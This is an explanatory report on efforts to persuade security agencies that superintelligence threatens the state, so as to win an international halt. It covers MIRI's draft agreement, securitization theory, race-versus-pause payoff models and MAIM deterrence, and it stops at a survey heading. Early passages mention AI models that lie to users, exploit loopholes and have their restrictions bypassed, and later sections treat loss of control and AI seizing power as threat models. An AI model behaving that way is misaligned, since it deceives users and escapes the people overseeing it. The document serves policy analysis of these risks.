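# Framing superintelligence as a national security threat to build support for a halt

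## The proposal to win security agencies over to a halt

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far surpasses humans in nearly every domain of thought. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind openly aim to build AI that outperforms people at most mental work, and some researchers and campaigners want governments to stop them. Some of these campaigners hope the security establishment will help: defense ministries, armed forces, intelligence agencies, national security staffs and the experts around them. They reason that people whose job is to protect the state may come to see superintelligence as a threat to its survival and press for an international agreement against building it.

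The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit founded in 2000 and based in Berkeley, California, has addressed security agencies directly. It began with technical work on AI safety and turned towards policy and public communication in 2023 and 2024.

### Why some people want a halt

MIRI worries most about loss of control, in which humans can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) traces this danger to how developers make today's systems. An AI's behavior comes from hundreds of billions of numbers, called weights, which an automated training process adjusts, rather than from instructions engineers write line by line. Nobody can read the system's goals from the weights or set the weights by hand to give it a particular goal.

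Alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, think it will not succeed before the first superintelligence arrives, because developers still fail at easier versions of the task. Users can write prompts that get around models' restrictions. Models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users, despite their developers' best efforts. If a far more capable system failed in the same way, people might not get a second attempt.

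Researchers disagree about how far the faults of present AI systems foretell a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers from top AI conferences, in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at all tasks, while most put the chance lower. MIRI (2026) calls catastrophe the most likely result if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. The case for a halt does not require that much pessimism, though. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is far more risk than societies tolerate elsewhere, for instance from nuclear power.

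Here, a halt means that states agree to stop the development of more capable general AI and enforce that agreement. A company that holds back a product for a few months has not halted. In a statement that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reproduced in his newsletter in 2026, senior figures from the major Western labs asked the US government to support tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They were asking for the means to control its speed, so meeting their request would not produce a halt.

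The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted goes much further. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, somewhat less than the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed, and would monitor runs down to a hundredth of that size. It would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence. Owners of more than 16 top-end AI chips, about $500,000 worth at 2025 prices, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. People could go on using existing AI. The halt might last decades, since no one knows how long alignment will take, and it would have to cover every country. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

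Scher, Abecassis and Barnett considered the plan technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but they conceded that the political will to do so did not exist. They kept that concession in the version published in July 2026 (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026). Campaigners look to security officials to help build the political will.

### Five steps from argument to agreement

For the proposal to work, five things have to happen:

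1. Officials hear the argument that superintelligence could escape human control.
2. They believe it, at least enough to act on it.
3. They see the AI itself as the threat, whoever builds it, and not chiefly a rival country that might build it first.
4. They prefer stopping to building, even though stopping binds their own side.
5. They have the power to bring about an agreement, at home and with other governments.

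Each step depends on the ones before it, so the whole plan is less likely to succeed than any single step. If every step had a four-in-five chance once the previous one had succeeded, the plan would work about one time in three. A halt also needs China as well as the United States, so something similar has to happen in Beijing, where different officials would be considering a different set of rivals.

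Some of the possible failures would also do more harm than others. If officials never hear the argument, or hear it and dismiss it, policy stays roughly where it was. But an official who accepts that superintelligence would be enormously powerful might conclude that China is the real danger, or that the safest course is to build it first. That official would then have a stronger reason to race than before. Much of the disagreement over the proposal is about how likely this outcome is.

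### Why campaigners seek out this audience

One attraction of the proposal is the authority that security agencies have with political leaders. A president who would ignore a nonprofit's report may still act on a warning from the intelligence services or the general staff. These institutions also have long experience with dangers that have not yet materialized and with treaties that prevent them.

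Arms control also matters in practice, because an agreement on AI would depend heavily on the security agencies. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would help to find the world's AI chips, partly by tracking supply chains and power consumption. States would monitor one another with what arms-control treaties call national technical means, such as satellite imagery and the interception of signals. That language comes from the treaty limiting anti-ballistic missiles, and similar clauses appear in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces and in New START of 2010. Challenge inspections, which are visits to suspected sites at another state's request, come from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the draft, the host country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in.

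The United States and China would also each run their own verification effort, built on their existing intelligence services, because neither is likely to trust anyone else's findings. The draft allows states, as a last resort, to sabotage or bomb facilities working towards superintelligence. Because security agencies would have to carry out the plan, campaigners could not rely on the support of environment or technology ministries alone.

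Finding secret AI projects would be hard for security agencies, but perhaps not hopeless. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, few enough to cover with interviews and ordinary intelligence work. They expect a determined intelligence service to notice any large secret project, but a handful of researchers with common hardware and a new idea would be much harder to find.

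Security officials also have standing across party lines, which is useful because a halt would have to outlast several governments. The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superintelligence built with current techniques would lead to human extinction. When MIRI's leaders sought endorsements for it, the response from national security professionals surprised them. MIRI's *New Endorsements for “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* lists praise from Jon Wolfsthal, who handled arms control on Barack Obama's National Security Council, and from Suzanne Spaulding, a former homeland security official who had worked in both Republican and Democratic administrations. Bayesian Investor's *Waking up to AGI* (2025) quotes the book's team as saying that they had approached only about seven national security professionals and that five gave strong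 praise.

That is weak evidence, though encouraging for the campaigners. The team chose whom to ask, and the endorsers it named no longer held the posts they were known for. One of them, the retired general Jack Shanahan, who set up the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, wrote that he doubted AI was on course to cause extinction. Many serving members of the legislative and executive branches declined to comment publicly, often after praising the book in private.

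Some advocates have also hoped that security officials have not yet made up their minds. After MIRI (2024) published its June newsletter, a reader urged the organization to concentrate on policymakers and national security people who did not yet hold strong views on AI. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), which draws on dozens of conversations with national security leaders, gives this hope some support, describing their community as only beginning to understand the implications. But the paper also argues that AI has made the present defense strategy inadequate, and it compares the change now needed to an earlier period when the country greatly expanded its science and military programs and built its doctrine around deterrence. Officials without settled views could therefore accept the warning about AI and still favor a remedy other than a halt.

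### How an issue becomes a security threat

The campaigners want to set off a process that scholars of international relations call securitization. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the standard definition in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, and Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) summarizes it. An issue is securitized when someone presents it as an immediate threat to the survival of something valued, and the people who matter accept both the threat and the need for measures that normal rules would not allow.

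The securitizing actor is the person or body that names the threat, usually someone with power or official standing. The referent object is the thing whose survival is said to be at stake. It is often the state, but it can be an economy, a religious community or the planet's climate. The audience is whoever has to be convinced, which may be the public or a small circle of political and military leaders. The audience's consent allows exceptional measures, from special surveillance powers to war.

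Road accidents kill far more people each year than terrorists do, yet governments deal with them through ordinary law and budgets, and most people accept them as a fact of life. After September 11, 2001, by contrast, political leaders (the actors) told their publics (the audience) that terrorists threatened the nation's existence (the referent object), and the publics largely agreed. Mass surveillance, limits on civil rights and years of war followed.

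In securitization theory, an attempt to frame something as a threat remains only a "securitizing move" if the audience is not persuaded, and politics carries on as before. An audience can be persuaded of a minor danger and not of a grave one, so the theory cannot establish whether superintelligence threatens anyone's survival. E-IR's *Securitisation Theory*, a textbook chapter, classes nongovernmental organizations, academics and think tanks as "functional actors", which help to shape the story about a threat but lack the power to lift it out of normal politics. MIRI is in that position. Security officials would first be the audience for its argument, and would then have to become the actors who carry it to presidents, legislatures and foreign counterparts.

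A campaigner may describe superintelligence as a threat to humanity, a framing scholars call macrosecuritization, but an official may then recast it as a threat to the nation. The framing also leaves open which exceptional measures a state should take. These could include a treaty that lets foreign inspectors into its data centers or a secret crash program to build superintelligence before anyone else does. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares the United States, the European Union and China, treats this as a limit of securitization theory. According to the paper, the theory explains well how AI reached the security agenda but is much less able to explain how states then respond, which depends heavily on the institutions each power already has.

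Wæver preferred issues to return to normal politics, because treating them as emergencies gives the state so much power. Some critics reply that certain dangers, including climate change, are dire enough to justify emergency treatment. People who want security agencies to take up superintelligence are making the same judgment about its dangers.

### Four futures and a request to the security community

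MIRI made its fullest appeal to security agencies in May 2025 with *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025). The paper describes four ways governments might respond to advanced AI and lists about 400 research questions.

In the future they favor, *Off Switch and Halt*, countries first build the Off Switch, which is the technical, legal and institutional machinery to stop dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. The Halt begins when governments use it and lasts until researchers have good grounds to think that development can safely resume.

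Under a *US National Project*, the US government races to build superintelligence through the kind of state-run effort often compared to the Manhattan Project. It hopes to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all rivals, and to use it to shut down competing projects abroad. *Light-Touch* is roughly the world of early 2025, in which private companies run AI development and governments mostly watch. In *Threat of Sabotage*, great powers restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead, an idea close to mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

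Barnett and Scher rated each future for the risk of four kinds of disaster. One of these is lock-in, a lasting bad order such as a stable worldwide dictatorship.

| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

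They find only the Halt acceptable. A national project would have to keep its lead, prevent theft, avoid provoking a war, keep control of AI systems that improve themselves, and then turn its lead into a stable peace. Failure at any of these could be disastrous. They doubt Light-Touch can last, because governments will want a say once AI affects the military balance, and it spreads dangerous capabilities to terrorists and hostile states. Mutual sabotage works only while each side can monitor the other's projects and disrupt them in time, and new technology could change that.

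The ratings are the two researchers' own judgments, and they are somewhat favorable to the Halt because its row describes one that governments have managed to build and enforce. The chance that they fail is listed among the drawbacks, as "difficult to implement". The high score for loss of control under a national project also depends on the premise that alignment is too hard to solve quickly. Someone who rejects that premise would lower the score, though the risks of war and dictatorship would remain.

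Barnett and Scher ask the US national security community for less than a halt. They want it to help answer the research questions, build the capability to stop dangerous AI work, and prepare for international agreements, so that a halt is possible if leaders ever choose one. People inside government are best placed to answer several of the questions, such as how to respond when another state breaks an agreement, which back channels could calm a crisis, and whether a president could legally stop AI development tomorrow. Scher and colleagues later added practical steps, including tracking where AI chips are, setting up hotlines between Washington and Beijing, and not building covert data centers.

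The proposal is deliberately modest because Barnett and Scher regard winning broad support from key decision makers as the most difficult hurdle. An Off Switch would also help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous capabilities, so an official could back it without believing that AI might escape control. But they acknowledge that much of the same work would serve a national project. An agency that knows where the world's chips are and how far ahead China is can use that knowledge to negotiate a halt or to win a race.

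Critics of the proposal warn that if a security establishment is told superintelligence could decide the fate of nations, it will want to have it first. They expect this to bring faster development, more secrecy and perhaps a government program to build the very technology the campaigners fear. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) examines 25 American texts and speeches from government, technical organizations and the press, and concludes that competition between states can undermine the coordination that a global danger requires. It recommends that governments manage AI through ordinary risk regulation rather than by focusing on threats and adversaries. Leicht's *Locked Down* is less hostile to security agencies and says they are right to take real dangers seriously, but argues that civilian agencies, legislators and outside bodies should share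 the resulting power to keep it from becoming concentrated.

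## Why superintelligence could threaten the state that builds it

Campaigners can only persuade officials who want to have superintelligence first by showing that building it would endanger their own state as well as its rivals. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating, because a state could lose its security in the course of winning. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rivals would sabotage any project that came close to success.

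Both papers assume, as advocates of a race already do, that superintelligence could bring a decisive strategic advantage. An official can accept their arguments without being sure that AI will escape human control, so they are easier to present to a defense ministry than a prediction of human extinction.

### The Manhattan trap

Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, and Futerman, of the University of Oxford, were responding to a proposal gaining support in Washington. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans across all or nearly all domains. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued earlier that year that states with superintelligence would completely dominate states without it.

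Katzke and Futerman accept two of the racers' assumptions for the sake of argument and ask what else follows from them. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The other is that governments understand this, act rationally and put their own survival first, a view of states called defensive realism. Without such an advantage, or without knowing about it, a government would have no reason to race.

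States racing to build superintelligence for a decisive advantage have to expect a sudden leap in military power rather than an ordinary technological lead. If AI improved military power gradually, other states could keep up with projects of their own, or see the danger coming and intervene. The racers also have to expect superintelligence to overcome nuclear deterrence, since a country that can still destroy its enemy's cities is not at that enemy's mercy.

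These expectations give rivals a reason to attack. If China or Russia believed that an American project would soon make their nuclear weapons useless, they would see it as a threat to their survival. They might strike data centers and chip factories before the project was finished, using cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons. They would be gambling that the United States would not answer a limited attack with all-out nuclear war.

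Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might escape this danger and find a problem with each. Its rivals might fail to grasp what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no one to race against. It might hide the project, but construction, power consumption and the movements of researchers would probably reveal it, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Or China might not attack because it expected to win, but that would mean a race so close that neither side could spare time for safety. Successful Chinese espionage would also erase the American lead, while preventing it would give China more reason to use force.

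The risk of war depends largely on how leaders in Beijing and Moscow would weigh a limited war against lasting subordination, and nobody has good evidence about that. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game on an AI race in which the states that had fallen behind regularly turned to military conflict. This makes the danger plausible, but the players didn't risk losing cities as real leaders would.

If the racers' assumptions are right, loss of control is also more dangerous. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is in general, but they point out that a system able to defeat every foreign army could also defeat its owner's. A sudden leap in capability would make control harder to keep, because methods that worked on weaker systems might fail on much stronger ones, and engineers would have little time to find replacements. A race would also draw people and money away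 from safety research.

Even if a state avoided war and kept control of its superintelligence, whoever directed the system could overpower the legislature and the courts as easily as they could overpower a foreign enemy. A race to build superintelligence in order to protect American democracy might therefore end that democracy.

The argument is strongest against people who expect the most from superintelligence. Someone who expects slow, steady gains can reject the idea of a sudden leap and much of the danger that depends on it. Katzke and Futerman reply that such a person has no reason to race for superintelligence either. A country can try to stay ahead in technology generally, as American policy already aimed to do, without a crash program to build one decisive system.

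### Can two rivals both hold back?

Advocates of a race often reply that the dangers of racing make no difference, because each side will race whatever the other does. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by racing whether or not the other does, so both race, although both would prefer that neither did.

Katzke and Futerman think the two powers face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers joint restraint to any other outcome, including racing alone, and races only if it expects the other to. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Joint restraint and a joint race are both stable, because a state that changed course alone would do worse, falling from 10 to 2 in the first case and from 1 to 0 in the second.

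With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. But the payoffs are based on the assumption that racing alone is a bad choice. Whether officials would agree depends on how likely they think a loss of control is.

The values in this illustrative example are invented. If both states refrain from racing, each gets 0. If either state loses control of its superintelligence, both lose 100. A state that wins the race and keeps control gains 25, and the other loses 60. If both race and neither loses control, each has a 50% chance of winning.

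Suppose the risk of losing control is 30% when one state races and 40% when both do, since competition leads them to cut corners. A lone racer then has a 70% chance of gaining 25 and a 30% chance of losing 100, for an expected payoff of 17.5 − 30 = −12.5, which is worse than the 0 it would get by holding back. A state that holds back while its rival races can expect 0.7 × (−60) + 0.3 × (−100) = −72. If both race, the average of winning (25) and losing (−60) is −17.5, so each can expect 0.6 × (−17.5) + 0.4 × (−100) = −50.5.

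Now suppose that officials put the two risks at only 5% and 10%. The table shows what one state can expect in each case.

| The state's choice | Risks 30% and 40%, rival holds back | Risks 30% and 40%, rival races | Risks 5% and 10%, rival holds back | Risks 5% and 10%, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −72 | 0 | −62 |
| Race | −12.5 | −50.5 | +18.75 | −25.75 |

The states are in a trust dilemma with the higher risks and a prisoner's dilemma with the lower ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice for each state whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if neither raced.

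If *p* is the lone racer's risk of losing control, racing alone is worth 25(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 25 − 125*p*, which is zero when *p* is 20%. An official should want to keep an agreement to stop if the risk is above that threshold, and to break it if the risk is lower. The threshold rises with the value of winning, and would be 33% if winning were worth 50. For the agreement to hold, both governments must believe the risk is above the threshold. If one thinks the risk is 30% and the other thinks it is 5%, the second will race.

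Even officials who accept the higher risks have no reason to stop alone. If the rival is certain to race, their expected loss is 50.5 from racing and 72 from holding back. They should hold back only if they think the rival is at least 63% likely to do the same. If they put the risks at 50% and 60%, that threshold falls to about 26%. Greater fear of losing control therefore makes up for some lack of trust, as Katzke and Futerman claim, but an official whose risk estimate is barely high enough to justify holding back would need to be almost certain that the rival would hold back too.

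Katzke and Futerman themselves give a case in which a state that cares about survival chooses to race. In their example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if it does not, and it regards Chinese domination as no better than loss of control. It races because building carries the smaller risk. A warning about extinction would not change that decision unless it raised the US estimate of the risk of losing control. An agreement could change the decision by lowering the estimated chance that China would build superintelligence. If inspections convinced Washington that this chance was 5%, holding back would be safer.

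Hendrycks and colleagues think rivalry could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control. They compare this with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and contrast it with the limit the physicist Arthur Compton set during the Manhattan Project, when he would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. Officials with a standard close to Compton's would refuse to race in either version of the example, but a state that fears conquest may accept a much higher risk.

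### Whether each side could check on the other

Because a trust dilemma depends on what each state expects its rival to do, states need a way to see whether a rival is complying. Arms control often fails at verification. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Katzke and Futerman use, explain that inspections have to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that they weaken the inspected country. This balance is hardest to strike when a technology's civilian and military uses look alike and when it is used throughout the economy. Both are true of AI in general, so Katzke and Futerman expect a treaty on all AI to fail.

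Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about a treaty that covers only superintelligence. A project using the methods of 2024 would need enormous data centers that satellites could see, and no economy yet depends on superintelligence. States could also separate the computers that train new models from those that run military systems, so that inspectors of the training computers would learn little about the military ones. They concede that verification would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed far less computing power.

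AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version of the paper, calls for talks between the United States and China, perhaps followed by an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites. It also appeals to Donald Trump's style of diplomacy, suggesting that he first take a strong stand against any attempt to build superintelligence, at home or abroad.

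### Self-interest without trust in the other side's goodwill

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) try to show in more detail when a selfish state would give up the race. They start with the payoffs as the racers see them and revise these in three steps. The payoff numbers only rank the outcomes.

| View of the race | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
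|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racers' view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Doubting a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Counting the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma and the bottom row is a trust dilemma. The change comes from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubts about a decisive advantage and from the benefits they expect from cooperation, such as joint safety research. The dangers of a race don't contribute to the change, because they subtract them only when both sides race, which leaves racing alone as attractive as before. But an AI that escapes from a side racing alone is just as dangerous to that side, as the invented example above assumes, so their table probably understates their case.

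The case that superintelligence could threaten the state that builds it rests on several separate dangers: AI that seizes power, deliberate misuse, preventive war, a series of smaller shocks that ends in collapse, and a gradual handover of decisions to machines. Making AI follow its owner's intentions would remove only the first of these. Laws, treaties and institutions have to deal with much of the rest, and a race leaves them less time to adapt.

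They add that a race makes safety research less useful. Many researchers work on tests that reveal when a model has become dangerous, but the results help only if the developer can stop. A state committed to winning may continue despite them.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They think such certainty is unrealistic, because a state's decision affects what its rival does. In mid-2025 they judged that governments were not yet in a real race to AGI, and they feared that an American program could start one by convincing China that it had to race too.

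### A model of when states would pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) works out how bad a catastrophe must seem before two selfish states would pause. The paper is not an independent check on the campaigners' case, because Dung is one of its seven authors and two others work at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

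In their model, each of two states either races or pauses. A race is faster but carries a 15% chance of catastrophe if the racing state wins, a figure the team bases on surveys of AI researchers. A pause carries no such risk. Four things then decide what a state should do:

- the gap in ability between the leader and the laggard;
- the winner's advantage, *W*, which runs from 0, where losing costs nothing, to 1, where the winner takes everything;
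- the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*;
- uncertainty about the technology, σ, which makes the better-placed state less sure of winning.

A state whose rival is pausing should also pause if

*C* ≥ [*W* / (1 − *s*)] × (1 − e<sup>−*B*</sup>) × *r* − 1.

Here *s* is the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe (0.85), and *r* is the rival's chance of winning if neither side races. *B* equals (1 − *s*)/σ and measures how much a racer gains by cutting corners. If the rival is racing, a state should pause only when

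*C* ≥ [*sW* / (1 − *s*)] × (e<sup>*B*</sup> − 1) × *r* − 1.

For two equally capable states, *r* is one half, and the formulas give these minimum values of *C*:

| Conditions | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, little uncertainty (*W* = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes everything, more uncertainty (*W* = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
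| Smaller winner's advantage, little uncertainty (*W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the top row, both states race if *C* is below 1.6, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Between 1.6 and 8.9 (Trust), each will pause if it expects the other to. Above 8.9 (Safe Harmony), each pauses whatever the other does. Greater uncertainty makes a pause easier to sustain, because cutting corners then gives less of an advantage. A smaller prize has the same effect.

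When the winner takes everything, losing without a catastrophe is worth 0. A *C* of 1.6 therefore means that the gap between defeat and catastrophe is 1.6 times the gap between victory and defeat. An official who considers foreign domination as bad as extinction has a *C* of 0, and would race under the conditions in either of the first two rows. To support a pause, officials must think catastrophe would be much worse than losing to China.

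The weaker state is harder to persuade to pause. If the leader has a 73% chance of winning and the other conditions match the top row, the leader will join a mutual pause once *C* reaches 0.4, but the laggard will not join until *C* reaches 2.8. If the gap between them is wider still, the model allows a fourth outcome, Subversion, in which the leader pauses for safety and the laggard races to overtake it. Campaigners who persuaded the US government could therefore find the Chinese government less willing to pause, even if both feared catastrophe equally.

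A pause in this model is also milder than the halt campaigners want, because the two states keep competing after they pause and one eventually builds a superintelligence that is certain to be safe. The model includes no penalty for waiting and no risk of war, so it cannot show whether states would keep up a halt for the decades MIRI's draft agreement allows for.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments have come to see uncontrolled AI as more harmful. They cite warnings from experts, opinion polls, the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, and the national AI safety institutes that followed. This evidence, most of it from 2023 and 2024, shows concern but doesn't measure how a government ranks catastrophe against defeat. The team itself says there currently seems to be limited room for a moratorium.

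### Deterrence by sabotage

A state might also give up the race because its rivals would not let it finish. This is the idea behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang named after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear powers from attacking one another. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang led the AI data company Scale AI when the paper appeared.

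A great power has a reason to threaten a rival's bid for dominance through superintelligence, whatever its officials think about loss of control. Losing control of a superintelligence would endanger everyone, but officials who dismiss that risk may still take very seriously the possibility that the rival keeps control and can dominate everyone else.

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses on an escalation ladder, from the mildest to the most violent:

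1. Spies watch the developer's communications, staff and buildings.
2. Saboteurs act in secret. They steal a model's weights, spoil its training or make its chips fail more often.
3. Hackers openly attack data centers or the power plants that supply them, or delete code.
4. Armed forces strike those data centers or power plants.
5. The conflict widens to attacks on many data centers, or to threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

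They think a state would struggle to protect itself. Above-ground data centers cannot survive hypersonic missiles. An underground data center would take three to five times as long to build and might cost several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could sabotage it during construction, and hackers and disloyal employees could still reach it once it was built.

If every government understands this, nobody should expect a bid for dominance to succeed, and superintelligence may be delayed without a treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat could also push states to accept inspections, since a country that can show its data centers are harmless is less likely to lose them. They recommend that states agree on the steps of the escalation ladder, build data centers far from cities and avoid fortifying them.

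The invented example shows how sabotage could restrain officials who see little risk of losing control. With a 5% risk of losing control, a lone racer expected to gain 18.75. But a rival may disable the project first, which in this example would leave the racer 10 worse off than if it had never begun. If the chance of such sabotage is above about 65%, racing alone is no longer worthwhile.

MAIM would not amount to a halt, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not want one. They reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it, and a treaty without verification or the threat of force would not hold. They also reject an American Manhattan Project for AI, which China could easily see and attack. They want states to compete in military AI and chip manufacturing, and they do not expect the standoff to last decades. An official could adopt their whole strategy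 and still hope to have superintelligence one day.

### Would the threats work?

Critics doubt that states could agree on what should trigger an attack, because AI improves gradually, whereas a nuclear launch is unmistakable. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, warn that a country could keep taking steps too small to justify a strike. Hendrycks has proposed that the trigger be the point at which thousands of AI systems carry out AI research without human help, which he and his colleagues call an intelligence recursion. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this trigger may come too late, since superintelligence might follow before a rival could notice and respond.

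Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, according to most forecasts. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise trigger. American generals have hinted that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have never said how devastating it would have to be, yet no rival has brought down the US power grid. A state could make its limits clear through talks, or through small acts of sabotage before large ones.

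This is a fair answer about vague threats, but a state still needs to know what is happening inside a foreign laboratory before it can decide to act. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the state to gain the right to inspect by threatening sabotage. MIRI calls this circular, because the threat is not believable until the state can already see when to carry it out. MIRI proposes setting the limit much earlier, at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of AI chips, which are easier to watch. That would bring MAIM closer to an enforced halt.

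A determined government might also hide or harden its project. Wildeford and Delaney think it could train models across many sites or underground, and rebuild what it lost. According to MIRI, even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the simulation exercises MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both projects but never stopped either.

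Hendrycks and Khoja answer that today's data centers are too large and give off too much heat to hide or bury easily, and that security at most AI companies is poor. Fortifying a project would alert rivals and take time and money away from the race. These points are convincing for the near future, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that chips and algorithms would keep improving during a standoff. A smaller, less visible project could eventually do the same work, so they expect sabotage to slow progress for a while but not end it.

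Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organization RAND raise a more basic doubt, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. They argue that a state loses much the same thing whether it gives up its project or has it sabotaged, so it might as well try to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a state that pressed on would also pay for defenses and face harsher measures later, but this answer depends on the upper rungs of the escalation ladder, where deterrence is most dangerous.

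It is also where the threats are hardest to believe. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear policy review did not rule out a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja say that any race to superintelligence would bring such dangers and that agreed rules would reduce them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could not tell whether deterrence or an open race would be more likely to end in nuclear war.

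They also point out that MAIM works only if governments already believe in it. At present, states treat training an AI model as ordinary business and a missile strike on a data center as an act of war. Security officials would have to reverse that judgment before the threats could restrain anyone, so MAIM depends on much the same change of mind as the campaign for a halt.

### How decisive would the advantage be?

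MAIM and the Manhattan trap both depend on the claim that the first state to build superintelligence could overpower the rest, which critics doubt for several reasons. Wildeford and Delaney observed in 2025 that China was only about six months behind the United States and that neither country had made a sudden leap. China could probably steal an American model if it fell further behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect that a state would need a very long lead to dominate, because a country with slightly weaker AI could still defend itself. The leading state would also have to manufacture new weapons, and slow progress in robotics could delay production.

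Nuclear weapons are a further obstacle to supremacy. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a December 2025 review, Delaney notes that a state can keep its nuclear command systems disconnected from outside networks. Even an attack that disabled most of an arsenal might leave dozens of warheads ready to launch, and few leaders would accept losing dozens of cities to gain supremacy.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that if AI took over AI research, a country half a year behind might face an opponent years ahead of it. They add that most AI companies are planning for this, and that governments cannot base their security on the hope that the companies are wrong. But AI would also be hardest to control during such a fast feedback loop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that the most likely route to a decisive advantage could well leave no human government with one.

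If the advantage is smaller than the racers think, they have less to gain by racing, but their rivals also have less reason to risk a war to stop them. Governments act on their expectations, though, so one that wrongly believes its enemy is about to gain total dominance may attack just as readily as one that is right.

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimated the probability of each step in this chain, with the United States as the leader and China as the state that would respond. The review gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, it gives a 60% chance that China will carry out sabotage serious enough to delay American development by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60% chance that the United States will back down. The combined probability is about 25%. These estimates are one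 researcher's judgments, and the slowdown they describe might last only six months, far short of a halt.

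## What national security professionals believe about losing control of AI

A government's choice between racing and stopping depends heavily on how likely its officials think a loss of control is. Researchers had often asked AI experts about this likelihood, but rarely people who work in defense and intelligence. In September 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, published what it believes is the first survey to ask them. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) report that most respondents saw a substantial chance of AI escaping human control within ten years. Far fewer saw a high risk that AI would kill millions of people. Their most common worry was what hostile states and terrorists might do with AI.

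### Who answered the survey

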